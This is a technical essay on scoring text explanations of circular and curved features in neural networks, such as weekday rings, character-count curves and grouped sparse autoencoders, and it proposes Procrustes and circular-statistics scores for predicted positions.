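No continuous formula can turn a point on the circle into one number without these problems. A formula is continuous if a small move round the circle changes the number only slightly. By the one-dimensional case of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every such formula gives the same number to some pair of opposite points.

The proof is short. Let f(θ) be the number for the point at angle θ, and let

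g(θ) = f(θ + π) − f(θ)

be the difference between the numbers for two opposite points. Moving half a turn swaps the two points, so g(θ + π) = −g(θ). If g is zero at the starting angle, the opposite points there already share a value. If it isn't, g has one sign at the start and the other sign half a turn later. A continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero, so somewhere in between g(θ) = 0, and the two opposite points have the same number.

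Distance gives the same value to both points in every opposite pair, and horizontal position gives the same value to the top and bottom of the circle. The angle gives each point a different value, but it has to jump from just under 360 degrees to 0. A scorer using one number must therefore treat either two opposite points as the same or two neighboring points as far apart.

Shared values of this kind do occur in single neurons. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. Fel and colleagues recovered the whole range of orientations in one block. As they turned a curve through 360 degrees, the block's vector followed a closed path. Part of that path, accounting for 18 percent of the variance, repeats every 180 degrees. They think this part explains an earlier observation that some curve neurons respond the same way to a curve after a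 half turn. Such a neuron's activation can't distinguish the two opposite orientations, however good the neuron's explanation is.

The theorem concerns a continuous circle, but the evidence so far favours seven separate states for weekdays. Seven days have no exact opposites, and it is easy to give each day its own number, but a similar limit applies. Let v(k) be the number for day k, let δ be the largest gap between the numbers of neighbouring days, and let h(k) = v(k + 3) − v(k), counting round the week. The seven values of h sum to zero, because each v appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So there are two consecutive days between which h goes from zero or above to zero or below. Since h changes by at most 2δ from one day to the next, its absolute value is at most δ on one of those two days.

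At least one pair of days three apart, the maximum on this circle, therefore has numbers at least as close together as those of some pair of neighbours. For example, numbering Monday to Sunday as 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 1 keeps all neighbours within 2, but it puts Wednesday (4) and Saturday (3) closer together than Tuesday (2) and Wednesday (4).

Computer vision researchers met the same difficulty when they trained networks to estimate how far an object has turned. Xiang and Li (2020) proved in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that any continuous rule that gives the angle of a rotation in the plane as one number is wrong by exactly half a turn for some rotation. Over one full turn, the true angle rises by 360 degrees, but the rule's output must return to its starting value. The gap between the two therefore changes by 360 degrees, so at some point the output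 is off by 180 degrees, or three and a half days on the weekday circle.

Using a second number removes the problem. In *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) note that the pair (cos θ, sin θ) changes smoothly all the way round the circle, while the angle as a single number jumps. In their experiments with three-dimensional rotations, networks that used representations with jumps still made errors of over 170 degrees at some angles after training. A language model acting as a simulator isn't trained to estimate rotations, and it can choose a day by name without passing through the values in between. But the researcher still compares its answer with a single number, which has the same jump. Researchers can avoid this by comparing points or the distances between them. Comparing distances also removes the dependence on a starting angle.

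### Positions on an open curve

A curve with two ends doesn't have this problem, because one number gives the position along it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve, a simulator given the explanation "the number of characters since the last line break" can predict the position, and its predictions will correlate strongly with the true values.

A single axis can work well for an open curve. Gurnee and colleagues' straight-line fit to the character count had an R² of 0.985, but for seven weekdays evenly spaced on a circle, the best possible straight-line fit to the day numbers reaches only 0.66. The choice of axis still matters on an open curve. Points on a half circle are in the right order along the line joining its two ends, but along the perpendicular line the two ends get the same value.

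However, the researcher can't read position along a curve directly from the network. One way to obtain it is to average the activations for each value of the concept, draw a curve through the averages, and match each token's activation to the nearest point on the curve. This requires deciding what the concept is before scoring an explanation of it. If the researcher orders the averages by year, the claim that the curve represents years is already part of the target. Fitting the curve on one set of texts and scoring on another would guard against fitting noise but wouldn't remove that assumption.

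The spacing of the points matters too. Suppose a curve has 11 values, numbered 0 to 10, and the distance along the curve grows with the square of the number. A simulator that predicted the right order but equal spacing would score a correlation of 0.96 instead of 1. A rank correlation compares only the order, so it would give 1 even to an explanation that was wrong about the spacing. Numbering the curve from the other end reverses the sign of either correlation, but this ambiguity is much smaller than the choice of starting point on a circle, because the curve has only two ends.

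One number can test a claim about position along an open curve. As with the angle, though, tokens without the feature have no position, so presence needs its own score. The position also contains no information about how the curve bends. A straight line, a half circle and a curve that twists through six dimensions can all have the same positions along them, so an explanation that correctly described the bends would score the same as one that left them out.

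### A real case: groups of directions scored by size

The clearest published example of the problem with distance comes from Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their autoencoder, SASA, is an SAE whose units are groups of directions. It processes an activation vector h in three steps:

1. For each group k, the encoder calculates a short list of coordinates, p_k = E_k h.
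2. It measures the length of each list, keeps the s groups with the greatest lengths and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining list by its group's directions, D_k, and adds the results to approximate h.

Coordinates inside a group can be negative, and using several at once is not penalized. A group can therefore represent a whole circle, whereas an ordinary SAE tends to cover it with several latents. A training penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

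On GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi used SASA with 4,096 groups of six directions each and 20 groups active per token. They compared it with three kinds of ordinary SAE (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) that had the same total of 24,576 directions, a target of 120 active latents per token and the same training text.

Some of the groups contain geometric structure. In Mistral 7B, the average positions of the twelve months within one group form a ring in calendar order. In GPT-2 small, one group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional space. The picture of a month circle in that group is weaker evidence, because it comes from a projection fitted to pull the months towards evenly spaced points in calendar order.

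To test how well text explanations fit the groups, they used AutoInterp, the automated interpretability test in SAEBench. *SAEBench* (2025) describes it as similar to detection scoring. For each unit, the scoring model classifies 14 excerpts: ten random ones, two from among the unit's strongest activations, and two from the rest of its activations, with stronger ones more likely to be included. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), each excerpt is 21 tokens long, and the score is the share classified correctly.

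The test requires one activation value per unit, but a SASA group has six coordinates, so Dalili and Mahdavi used the length of the vector the group adds to the reconstruction. This length is the distance from the centre.

They also ran a test that uses the coordinates, on ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, colours and countries. For each family, they chose the one SASA group, or up to six ordinary latents, that best detected the family as a whole. They then trained a linear classifier on the chosen units' values to predict which member of the family was present, such as Tuesday.

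| Method | AutoInterp | Predicting the family member |
|---|---|---|
| SASA | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Ordinary SAEs | 86.3% to 88.4% | 68.9% (best of the three) |

SASA did worst on AutoInterp, the test of explanations. The difference was about half an excerpt in 14, which is larger than the variation between repeated runs (at most 0.5 points). On predicting the member, which tests what the units contain, SASA led by 17 points.

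The excerpts for the GPT-2 group that responds to dates show how length alone can miss the day of the week. The group's five highest activations are 14.9, 14.9, 14.7, 14.6 and 14.5, in news sentences about events on a Monday, a Friday, a Wednesday and two Tuesdays. Any five top activations would be close together, but these come from four different days. An explainer given only the lengths would have no reason to mention that the days differ, and mentioning it would not help the scoring model predict the lengths.

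Another GPT-2 group received the explanation "titles and awards related to sports and competitions". Inside the group, the names of sports, championships and awards form three clusters. Naming all three categories might help a model recognise activating excerpts, but adding that they form separate clusters would not, because the correct answer is "active" for excerpts from any of the three.

Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that the activation pattern of a group combining several related values may be harder to capture in a single description. This is a plausible reason for the lower AutoInterp score, since "days, months, years and seasons" is a broader category than most latents have, and a short explanation could easily miss part of it.

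Reducing each group to its length explains why the extra information in the groups couldn't raise the score. It doesn't by itself explain why the score was lower, because on the ideal circle the same reduction gives "names of days of the week" a perfect score. The breadth of the groups is a separate problem, and a better explainer could fix that but not the use of length.

Some of the difference in AutoInterp scores could come from factors other than the use of groups. SASA reconstructs activations less accurately than the ordinary SAEs. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-2 small kept 98.7 percent of its predictive performance, compared with 99.6 or 99.7 percent for the ordinary SAEs, on a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0 percent. The loss was therefore three to four times as large with SASA. The training also differed in some details, such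 as how the inputs were normalised.

AutoInterp also isn't simulation scoring. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes simulation and detection as the two dominant approaches, but their scores agree only moderately. Simulation scores for the same groups might therefore show a larger gap or none. Even so, if the true value was the length, they wouldn't reflect the angle either.

The member-prediction test favours SASA in one respect, because a unit qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" would normally fail that requirement, even though it identifies Tuesday perfectly. The 68.9 percent therefore measures only what a few broad latents contain, rather than the whole SAE. When Dalili and Mahdavi allowed four groups or 24 latents per family, the figures rose to 94.8 percent for SASA and 86.7 percent for the best ordinary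 SAE, which cut SASA's lead by more than half.

The test also doesn't check whether the days are arranged in a circle. A linear classifier could identify all seven days even if they formed seven clumps in a random order, as long as the clumps were far enough apart. The 86.2 percent result is good evidence that the groups' coordinates contain information that distinguishes the members of a family, and that this information is lost when only the groups' lengths are kept. Neither test addresses whether a text explanation could predict those coordinates.

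## Covering a shape with many one-number features

A defender of simulation scoring could reply that predicting a point's coordinates is unnecessary. SASA's groups have coordinates, but an ordinary SAE has only latents. It usually covers a circle with several latents, each active on one part. A latent that is active only on "Tuesday" has one activation per token, and the explanation "the word Tuesday" lets a simulator predict that activation almost perfectly. Seven such high-scoring explanations would seem to account for the whole weekday circle.

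Experiments on artificial data support this picture. Engels and colleagues trained tiny SAEs on points spread evenly round a circle. An SAE with two latents had to use both for every point. In an SAE with ten, the latents' directions spread out round the circle, and only some were active at each point. The training penalty on active latents favours this kind of covering, which researchers call tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), found the same behaviour in SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, and showed that tiling can slightly lower the training loss. They point out that an SAE might therefore use latents to tile a circle instead of using them to represent rarer features.

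### Ten latents for the character count

The best example from a working model is Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count, a twisting curve with 95 percent of its variance in six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve using a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that covers several layers at once. For ten of these latents, average activation varied strongly and smoothly with the character count. One latent was active when the line was about 35 to 55 characters long, and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges got wider as the count increased, and at most counts two of the ten latents were active.

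Gurnee and colleagues then rebuilt the activations from those ten latents alone and averaged the results for each count. The rebuilt curve stayed close to the original, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions. Ten latents are enough for 150 counts because the relative strengths of two neighbouring latents show where the count lies between them.

Gurnee and colleagues call the two descriptions dual, meaning that the ten latents and the curve describe the same object. But they think that using only the latents carries a "complexity tax", because the description has more pieces than it needs. For example, to predict a line break the model has to compare the character count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. Describing this comparison with latents takes a long list of interactions between count latents and width latents. In the geometric description, an attention head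 (a component that moves information between tokens) rotates one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 at most before the rotation, and the matching pairs have a similarity close to 1 after it.

The geometric description also has a drawback, because someone has to know which quantity to plot. This is easy for a character count but much harder for a concept with no obvious scale.

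The defence also needs each latent to have a good explanation, and the character count example gives less support for this. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but the differences between them were not obvious from the activating examples. They became clear only when the researchers tested the latents on artificial text with known line widths. An explainer that sees only a latent's top excerpts would probably write "text with line breaks" for many of them. An explainer that could run its own tests might solve this practical problem.

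Dictionaries of three different sizes had latents with very similar ranges, which suggests that the division into ten is close to canonical rather than an accident of training. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line, where the count is zero, anchors the division. They also found some splitting, with three latents active on roughly the same range of counts but at different line widths.

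A circle has no endpoint to fix where the latents go, and Engels and colleagues saw no natural choice of directions in their ten-latent toy SAE. Real weekday activations form clumps, which may determine which part of the circle each latent covers. But on an evenly filled circle, a second training run could produce different latents, and so different explanations, for the same shape.

### Scores that ignore the arrangement

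Suppose that the explainer does its job and all seven weekday latents have perfect explanations. Let aⱼ be the list of latent j's activations, pⱼ the simulator's predictions and dⱼ the latent's direction. The score for latent j is r(aⱼ, pⱼ), while the SAE's approximation of the activation vector for token i is

x̂ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ dⱼ

plus a constant. The directions appear in the approximation but not in the score. If the activations and the explanations stay the same, the directions can point anywhere without changing any of the seven scores.

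The table shows four arrangements of the days. In each one, every latent is active only on its own day. The rings have radius 1, neighbouring days on the line are 1 apart, and the directions at right angles have length 1.

| Arrangement | Distance from Monday to Tuesday | Distance from Monday to Sunday | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring in calendar order | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Ring in alphabetical order | 1.95 | 1.56 | 1 |
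| Straight line in calendar order | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Seven directions at right angles | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

In a real SAE, the arrangement of the days restricts which activations are possible. The simplest encoders activate a latent when a weighted sum of the coordinates passes a threshold. On a straight line, such a sum is always largest at one of the ends, so no latent could be active on Thursday alone. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the latents with the largest values, could still give each day its own latent. So seven high scores might rule out some arrangements for some SAEs, but they wouldn't distinguish the ring in calendar order from the ring in alphabetical order.

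Each latent's direction is in the SAE's weights, so a researcher can measure how the directions are arranged and needs text only to say what each latent responds to. This approach is reasonable, but the simulation scores then support only the labels. If a report on the SAE adds that the directions for the seven days of the week form a ring in calendar order, none of the seven scores tests that claim.

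### Partial credit from overlapping ranges

When latents overlap, as they do for the character count, an explanation can earn a higher score by also naming neighbouring values. For example, suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on Tuesday, 4 on Monday and Wednesday, and 0 on everything else. The table gives scores for this latent on a text in which the seven day names appear equally often, first with no other words and then with so many other words that the averages are close to zero.

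| Explanation | Day names only | Mostly other words |
|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| "Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday", all equally | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| "Tuesday, and less strongly Monday and Wednesday" | 1 | 1 |
| "Tuesday, and less strongly Thursday and Saturday" | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The last two rows assume that the simulator turns "less strongly" into a 4. Naming the right neighbours raises the score and naming the wrong ones lowers it, so the score tests a claim about which days are close together. Seven explanations of this kind could distinguish a ring from a line. Mentioning Sunday in the explanation of the Monday latent raises its score if that latent is weakly active on Sunday, and lowers it if the week is an open line with no such overlap.

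How much credit is available depends on the overlap. If the activation on each neighbour is a fraction q of the peak, and most tokens are other words, "Tuesday" alone scores

1 / √(1 + 2q²).

With q = 0.4 this is 0.87, so naming the neighbours could add at most 0.13. With q = 0.1 it is 0.99, and naming them hardly matters. There is evidence that weekdays act as seven separate states, so there is little reason to expect a large overlap between them. Explainers are also likely to miss the neighbours, because they usually work from a latent's strongest activations.

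Detection gives more credit for naming the neighbours and none for getting the activation strengths right. If Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday each supply a third of the activating excerpts and the non-activating excerpts mention no weekdays, the explanation "Tuesday" has a balanced accuracy of 0.67, compared with 1 for "Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday".

Even with large overlaps, the scores measure only which inputs share a latent. The latents' directions can still change without affecting the scores, and the scores give no information about the distance between latents that never overlap. In the character count, neighbouring latents have similar directions, latents further apart have negative similarity, and latents further apart still have positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and attribute it to packing a sharply bending curve into few dimensions. Ten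 perfect explanations would put the ranges in the right order, but they wouldn't reveal the ringing or the bends that let an attention head align the curve with the line width.

### How SAEs cover manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

Tiling isn't the only way for an SAE to represent a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues compare it with what they call capture, in which a small fixed group of latents represents the whole manifold. A group S captures a manifold if

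‖x − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on it, where zᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i, ε is a small error, and S has no more latents than the manifold has embedding dimensions. That would be two for a flat circle. Under capture, the same latents are active everywhere on the circle and their strengths act as coordinates. An explanation of one of them would have to describe a position along one axis, with all the problems of scoring a circle one axis at a time.

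In the cleanest kind of tiling, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, each latent has its own region and few latents are active at once. Dilution lies between capture and shattering. Several latents overlap in every region, and covering the whole manifold takes many more latents than it has dimensions. A researcher may then find several latents with nearly the same explanation, or latents with mixed ranges that no short explanation fits.

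To see when each occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, and added four of them together in each sample. They trained TopK SAEs with 3 to 25 active latents. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and when many more were active, the SAEs diluted each manifold.

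Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well a limited number of latents could reconstruct each manifold. Reconstructions kept improving as the number of latents rose well past the manifold's number of dimensions, then levelled off. They conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute manifolds. When they coloured each point in the weekday circle's space by its most active latent, the circle looked tidier because different days fell in different latents' regions, but the borders between regions depended on the type of SAE.

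The latents for years show how a good label can leave out the geometry. In most of the SAEs, some latents were active only on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. "Years ending in 7" is a simple explanation that a simulator could easily use. A latent like this covers many short stretches of the curve, spaced ten years apart. You can't tell from its label, or even from its exact activations, that 1997 lies between 1996 and 1998.

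Different SAEs also divided the same manifolds differently. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents' directions agreed only weakly between SAEs, although their activations on points from a single manifold agreed strongly. So the average score of the latents covering a manifold depends on how the SAE happened to divide the manifold, as well as on how well anyone has understood it.

Before anyone can describe a manifold as a whole, they have to find the latents that belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, to group latents by when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it isn't, and fitted the probability of each pattern of activity as

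p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. After accounting for all the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture gives mostly positive couplings, shattering gives strongly negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. Latents that are strongly coupled to each other, with either sign, are candidates for representing the same manifold.

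The couplings clearly separated the top three latents for each of days, colours and temperature into their three groups, but similarity of direction did not. This test covered only nine latents, and similarity of direction was enough to find the weekday circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The couplings also revealed a manifold nobody had been looking for, which represents degrees of uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because dilution blurs the patterns it depends on.

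Finding the group does not reveal its shape. If the seven day latents never overlap and the days are equally common, each latent excludes every other to the same degree. The couplings then show that the seven belong together but not which days are neighbours.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is partly why automated interpretability is difficult. They think latents that cover a manifold make sense only as a group, so someone who inspects them one at a time will find no meaning or invent a false one. They infer this from the geometry, not from an experiment. The claim seems too strong for clean tiling, where "the word Tuesday" is a true and useful explanation of a latent. It fits dilution much better and capture best, because a latent that is one axis of a circle has no natural meaning of its own.

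### Which features suit one number at a time

Someone choosing a scoring method needs to know whether a multi-dimensional feature is reducible, meaning that it is really several simpler ones. If a and b are the two parts that some choice of axes gives, the feature has to meet one of two conditions:

- It is separable, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- It is a mixture, so that the feature sometimes occupies only part a, with b fixed at zero, and the rest of its distribution doesn't overlap with those cases.

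Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

S = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information between the two parts and the minimum is over rotations. For a plane, they try 1,000 angles, divide the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle and estimate the mutual information from the counts. An index near zero means that the feature is close to separable.

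The mixture index looks for a narrow band that contains as many points as possible:

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]).

Here f is the feature's value, v is a direction, c is a shift, and ε = 0.1 sets the width of the band. A high index means the feature often has almost no extent along some direction, as it would if that direction belonged to a different feature.

Latitude and longitude are the separable example. If the two were independent, one rotation would reduce the mutual information to zero. For real places they are only roughly independent, since land isn't spread evenly over the globe. Dog breeds are the example of a mixture. Ten equally common breeds would give a mixture index of 0.9, because nine tenths of the points have a value of exactly zero along any one breed's axis.

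Weekdays exclude one another, as breeds do, but they share a plane instead of each having its own axis. On the ideal circle, a narrow band can contain at most two of the seven days, which gives a mixture index of 0.29. Identifying one of seven equally common days takes 2.81 bits, and the two coordinates share at least 1.95 bits of information at every rotation. The ideal circle is therefore neither a mixture nor separable. In GPT-2 small, the weekday group ranked 9th of 1,000 groups of latents on a measure that combines the two indices. The year group ranked 15th and the month group 28th.

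An irreducible feature may still suit one number if, like years, it lies on an open curve.

| Feature | Type | How to score an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | Separable | One number for each coordinate |
| Dog breeds | Mixture | One number for each breed |
| Years | Irreducible, open curve | One number for presence and one for position |
| Weekdays | Irreducible, closed curve | One number for presence, and points or distances for position |

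A researcher who only wants labels for weekday latents can still use simulation scores. The choice in the last row matters when an explanation includes the positions of the days relative to each other. A claim about how the curve bends needs a further test for any of the irreducible features.

The indices vary by degree, with no set cut-off, and they depend on the text that supplies the activations. Several groups that ranked near the top had no obvious meaning, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether these are real features that they failed to interpret. Their definition is purely statistical, so a feature can pass both tests even if the model never uses its shape.

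### A circle that the model does not add with

The months in Llama-3.1-8B are an example of this. The model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8, not by moving around the month circle. Feucht and colleagues found the same for weekdays and hours.

Part of the evidence is where the circle appears. Feucht and colleagues could recover it at every layer on the token that names the month or day in the question. The model combines that month or day with the number of steps at layer 18, on the last token of the prompt. On that last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

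They also moved activations between prompts. When they moved the part representing the sum in "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Moving activations the other way, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, tended to produce 14. Across the questions about months, this gave the expected sum over 60 percent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as correct. Sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, even though both correspond to March and would be the same point on a month circle.

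At layer 18, the model does represent the sum with several circular features. They repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, among other periods, which suits ordinary decimal arithmetic better than a week of seven days. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer. Without them, accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. One of the 28 is active when the sum is odd, which is easy to explain with one number per token. But the neurons whose activations repeat every five numbers work as a group, and the angle of their combined output gives the sum's remainder after division by five.

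Engels and colleagues had earlier concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles in similar questions. When they changed the day's position on the circle, the answer changed too. In early layers, the effect was almost as large as when they replaced the whole layer's activations. The two findings are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the position on the token that names the day, where Feucht and colleagues also find a circle. If later layers get the day from this circle, changing it should change the answer, whether those layers rotate the circle or add whole numbers.

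Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions about moving forwards in time. The model might use the ring for other questions, such as how many months there are between July and September. For the questions they studied, the activations on the day's token form a ring in calendar order, but the model doesn't add days by moving round it. An explanation that described the ring but also claimed that the model adds days by moving round it could still predict every day's position correctly.

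## Scoring predicted positions and distances

Current simulator prompts have no way for the simulator to answer with a position. Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, ask it for a list of numbers from 0 to 10, one for each text. The smallest change that could let a geometric explanation receive credit is to ask for a point, an angle or a set of distances instead, and to compare the whole predicted arrangement with the true one.

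The statistics for comparing arrangements are decades old, and researchers have used most of them on language models, usually to compare one model's activations with another's. Having a simulator produce the arrangement from a text explanation is a proposal, so the weekday scores below are calculated for the ideal circle, not measured in an experiment.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Find the true position of each input on the feature's manifold.
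2. Choose inputs that cover the whole manifold.
3. Score presence separately, with an ordinary simulation or detection score.
4. Have the simulator read the explanation and predict a position for each input.
5. Align the predicted arrangement with the true one and measure how well they match.
6. Compare the result with the scores of random arrangements.

### Finding the true positions

For weekdays, a researcher can put all seven day names into the same set of sentences, average the activations for each day, and project the averages onto the plane of the circle. Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding text moves the activations for all seven days together, so it matters that every day appears in the same sentences.

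This works only if someone already knows that the feature concerns weekdays. Block-sparse featurizers can supply positions without that knowledge. Fel and colleagues approximate an activation vector as a sum of contributions z_g D_g, where D_g is a small block of directions and z_g is the vector of coordinates in that block. In the simplest of their three versions, only the blocks whose coordinate vectors have the largest norms are active. The second version also requires the directions in a block to be at right angles to each other, and the third reduces every coordinate vector's norm by a learned amount, which sets the smallest vectors to zero.

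Each active block gives two readings:

presence = ‖z_g‖

position = z_g D_g V_gᵀ

The columns of V_gᵀ are the principal components of the block's contributions across many inputs, so the coordinates are ordered by how much they vary. If the contributions are spread evenly around a circle, the choice of axes is still arbitrary, so the scoring step has to ignore rotation.

Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial data made by adding together known shapes such as circles and spheres. Their blocks recovered between 93 and 97 percent of the variance of each shape. The best possible result was 99 percent, and a TopK SAE recovered about 53 percent. The test was favourable because the artificial data satisfied the method's assumptions. On DINOv3, an image model, blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used about three on average.

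Their results on real networks come from image models. For language models, the groups in SASA provide similar coordinates, including the ring of months in Mistral 7B. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the usual SAE training objective rewards adding directions inside a plane that the SAE already covers, which helps explain why an ordinary SAE doesn't supply just two coordinates for a circle.

The regions that Shafran and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B are another possible source of positions, because each activation has coordinates relative to its region's centre. The method recovered only about 38 percent of the variance in Fel and colleagues' artificial data, because it treats each activation as coming from one region, while the data was made by adding several shapes together. Adding up the contributions of several regions raised the figure to about 88 percent.

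### Choosing inputs and scoring presence

Simulation scoring mostly uses the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. On a circle that represents days, these inputs could all refer to the same day if its points lie slightly farther from the centre. A position test needs about equal numbers of inputs from every part of the manifold. When nobody knows what the feature represents, a researcher can divide the circle into equal sectors and draw inputs from each.

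Unequal numbers of inputs per day also inflate some scores. If half the inputs are Mondays and the other half are spread evenly over all seven days, a simulator that gives every input the same angle would score 0.5 on the mean resultant length, a measure of angular agreement explained below. With equal numbers of each day, it would score 0.

Presence needs its own score because it can outweigh position in a combined score. Weekday activations form a cone, and weekday names differ from other tokens mostly along its axis. Suppose that half the tokens are weekday names, that their ring has a radius of 1, and that the other tokens lie at the cone's tip, 2 units from the ring's centre. Knowing only whether a token is a weekday name would then explain two thirds of the variance in position. Scoring position only on weekday names keeps an explanation from getting credit for position when it predicts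 only presence.

The explainer needs the same spread of inputs as the simulator. It should receive examples from every sector of the circle, each labelled with its position, because it cannot infer the circle from only the five strongest excerpts without their coordinates.

### Asking the simulator for a position

For an open curve, the simulator can return one number for the position along the curve. For a circle, it can return either an angle or a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Features with more dimensions need more coordinates, and it may be hard for a language model to produce, say, six coordinates from a verbal description.

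All the predictions must use the same starting point and direction around the circle. If the simulator handles each sentence in a separate prompt, it might put Monday at the top of the circle in one answer and on the right in another. The researcher can avoid this by asking for all the positions in one prompt or by specifying a convention, such as "put Monday at angle zero and Tuesday at a positive angle". The convention doesn't need to match the network's own axes.

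If the simulator gives probabilities, the code should average the days' points on the circle rather than their angles. When Sunday and Monday are equally likely, averaging their day numbers, 6 and 0, gives Thursday. Averaging their points gives a position midway between Sunday and Monday, 0.90 of the radius from the centre. Equal probabilities for all seven days give the centre itself, which sensibly represents complete uncertainty.

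### Aligning the predictions with the truth

Procrustes analysis is the standard way to compare two arrangements while ignoring how each one is turned, flipped, shifted or scaled. Let X be a table of the true positions, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and let P be the matching table of predictions. After subtracting each column's average, the analysis finds the scale s and the rotation or reflection Q that minimise

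‖X − sPQ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A singular value decomposition gives the answer directly:

PᵀX = UΣVᵀ, Q = UVᵀ, s = tr(Σ) / ‖P‖²

Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the singular values. The share of variance explained is

R² = tr(Σ)² / (‖X‖² × ‖P‖²).

The Python library SciPy has a function for Procrustes analysis that returns a "disparity" of 1 − R². With one coordinate, R² is the square of the Pearson correlation. The Procrustes score therefore extends the simulation score to more dimensions, except that it ignores the sign of the correlation.

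Researchers already use this alignment on language-model activations. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) finds the rotation that best matches a model's activations for statements in one language to its activations for the same statements in English. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses the version with scaling and reflection to compare patterns derived from language models with those from human ratings.

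*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three limitations of Procrustes analysis: both arrangements need the same number of dimensions, the relationship between them has to be linear, and the researcher has to know which points correspond. The first and third matter little here, because the researcher chooses how many coordinates to request and knows which input each prediction is for. The restriction to linear relationships is useful, because a nonlinear alignment could bend the predictions and hide mistakes about the shape.

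When the simulator returns angles, circular statistics offers a simpler score. Berens (2009), in *CircStat*, points out that the usual statistical techniques don't work for directional data, and provides a toolbox of ones that do. Let eₖ be the predicted angle minus the true angle for input k, and let n be the number of inputs. The mean resultant length of the errors is

R̄ = (1/n) √[ (Σ cos eₖ)² + (Σ sin eₖ)² ].

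The mean resultant length of the angular errors, R̄, is 1 if every error is the same and 0 if the errors cancel out around the circle, so a wrong starting point doesn't lower the score. The direction around the circle is also arbitrary unless the prompt fixes it, so the researcher should calculate R̄ again with the signs of the predicted angles flipped and keep the higher value. If the true points and the predicted points are both evenly spaced, the square of the value kept equals the Procrustes R².

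A circular correlation compares the differences between angles. Fisher and Lee's version from 1983 is

ρ = Σ sin(θⱼ − θₖ) sin(θ̂ⱼ − θ̂ₖ) / √[ Σ sin²(θⱼ − θₖ) × Σ sin²(θ̂ⱼ − θ̂ₖ) ],

where θ is a true angle, θ̂ is a predicted one, and the sums run over all pairs of inputs. Another common version measures each angle from the average direction of its list. That version fails on the ideal weekday circle, because seven evenly spaced days have no average direction.

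### Scores for the weekday circle

The table applies these scores to the ideal circle. The last column gives the number of possible orders of the seven days with a mean resultant length at least as high.

| Predicted arrangement | Mean resultant length | Variance explained | Circular correlation | Orders scoring as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar order, correct start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 360 |
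| Calendar order, one day too far round | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 360 |
| Calendar order, running backwards | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 of 360 |
| Two neighbouring days swapped | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 8 of 360 |
| Alphabetical order | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 190 of 360 |

The prediction that is off by one day now scores 1, whereas linear correlation on the day numbers gave it 0.25. This is intended, because the explanation describes the whole arrangement correctly and the starting point was arbitrary.

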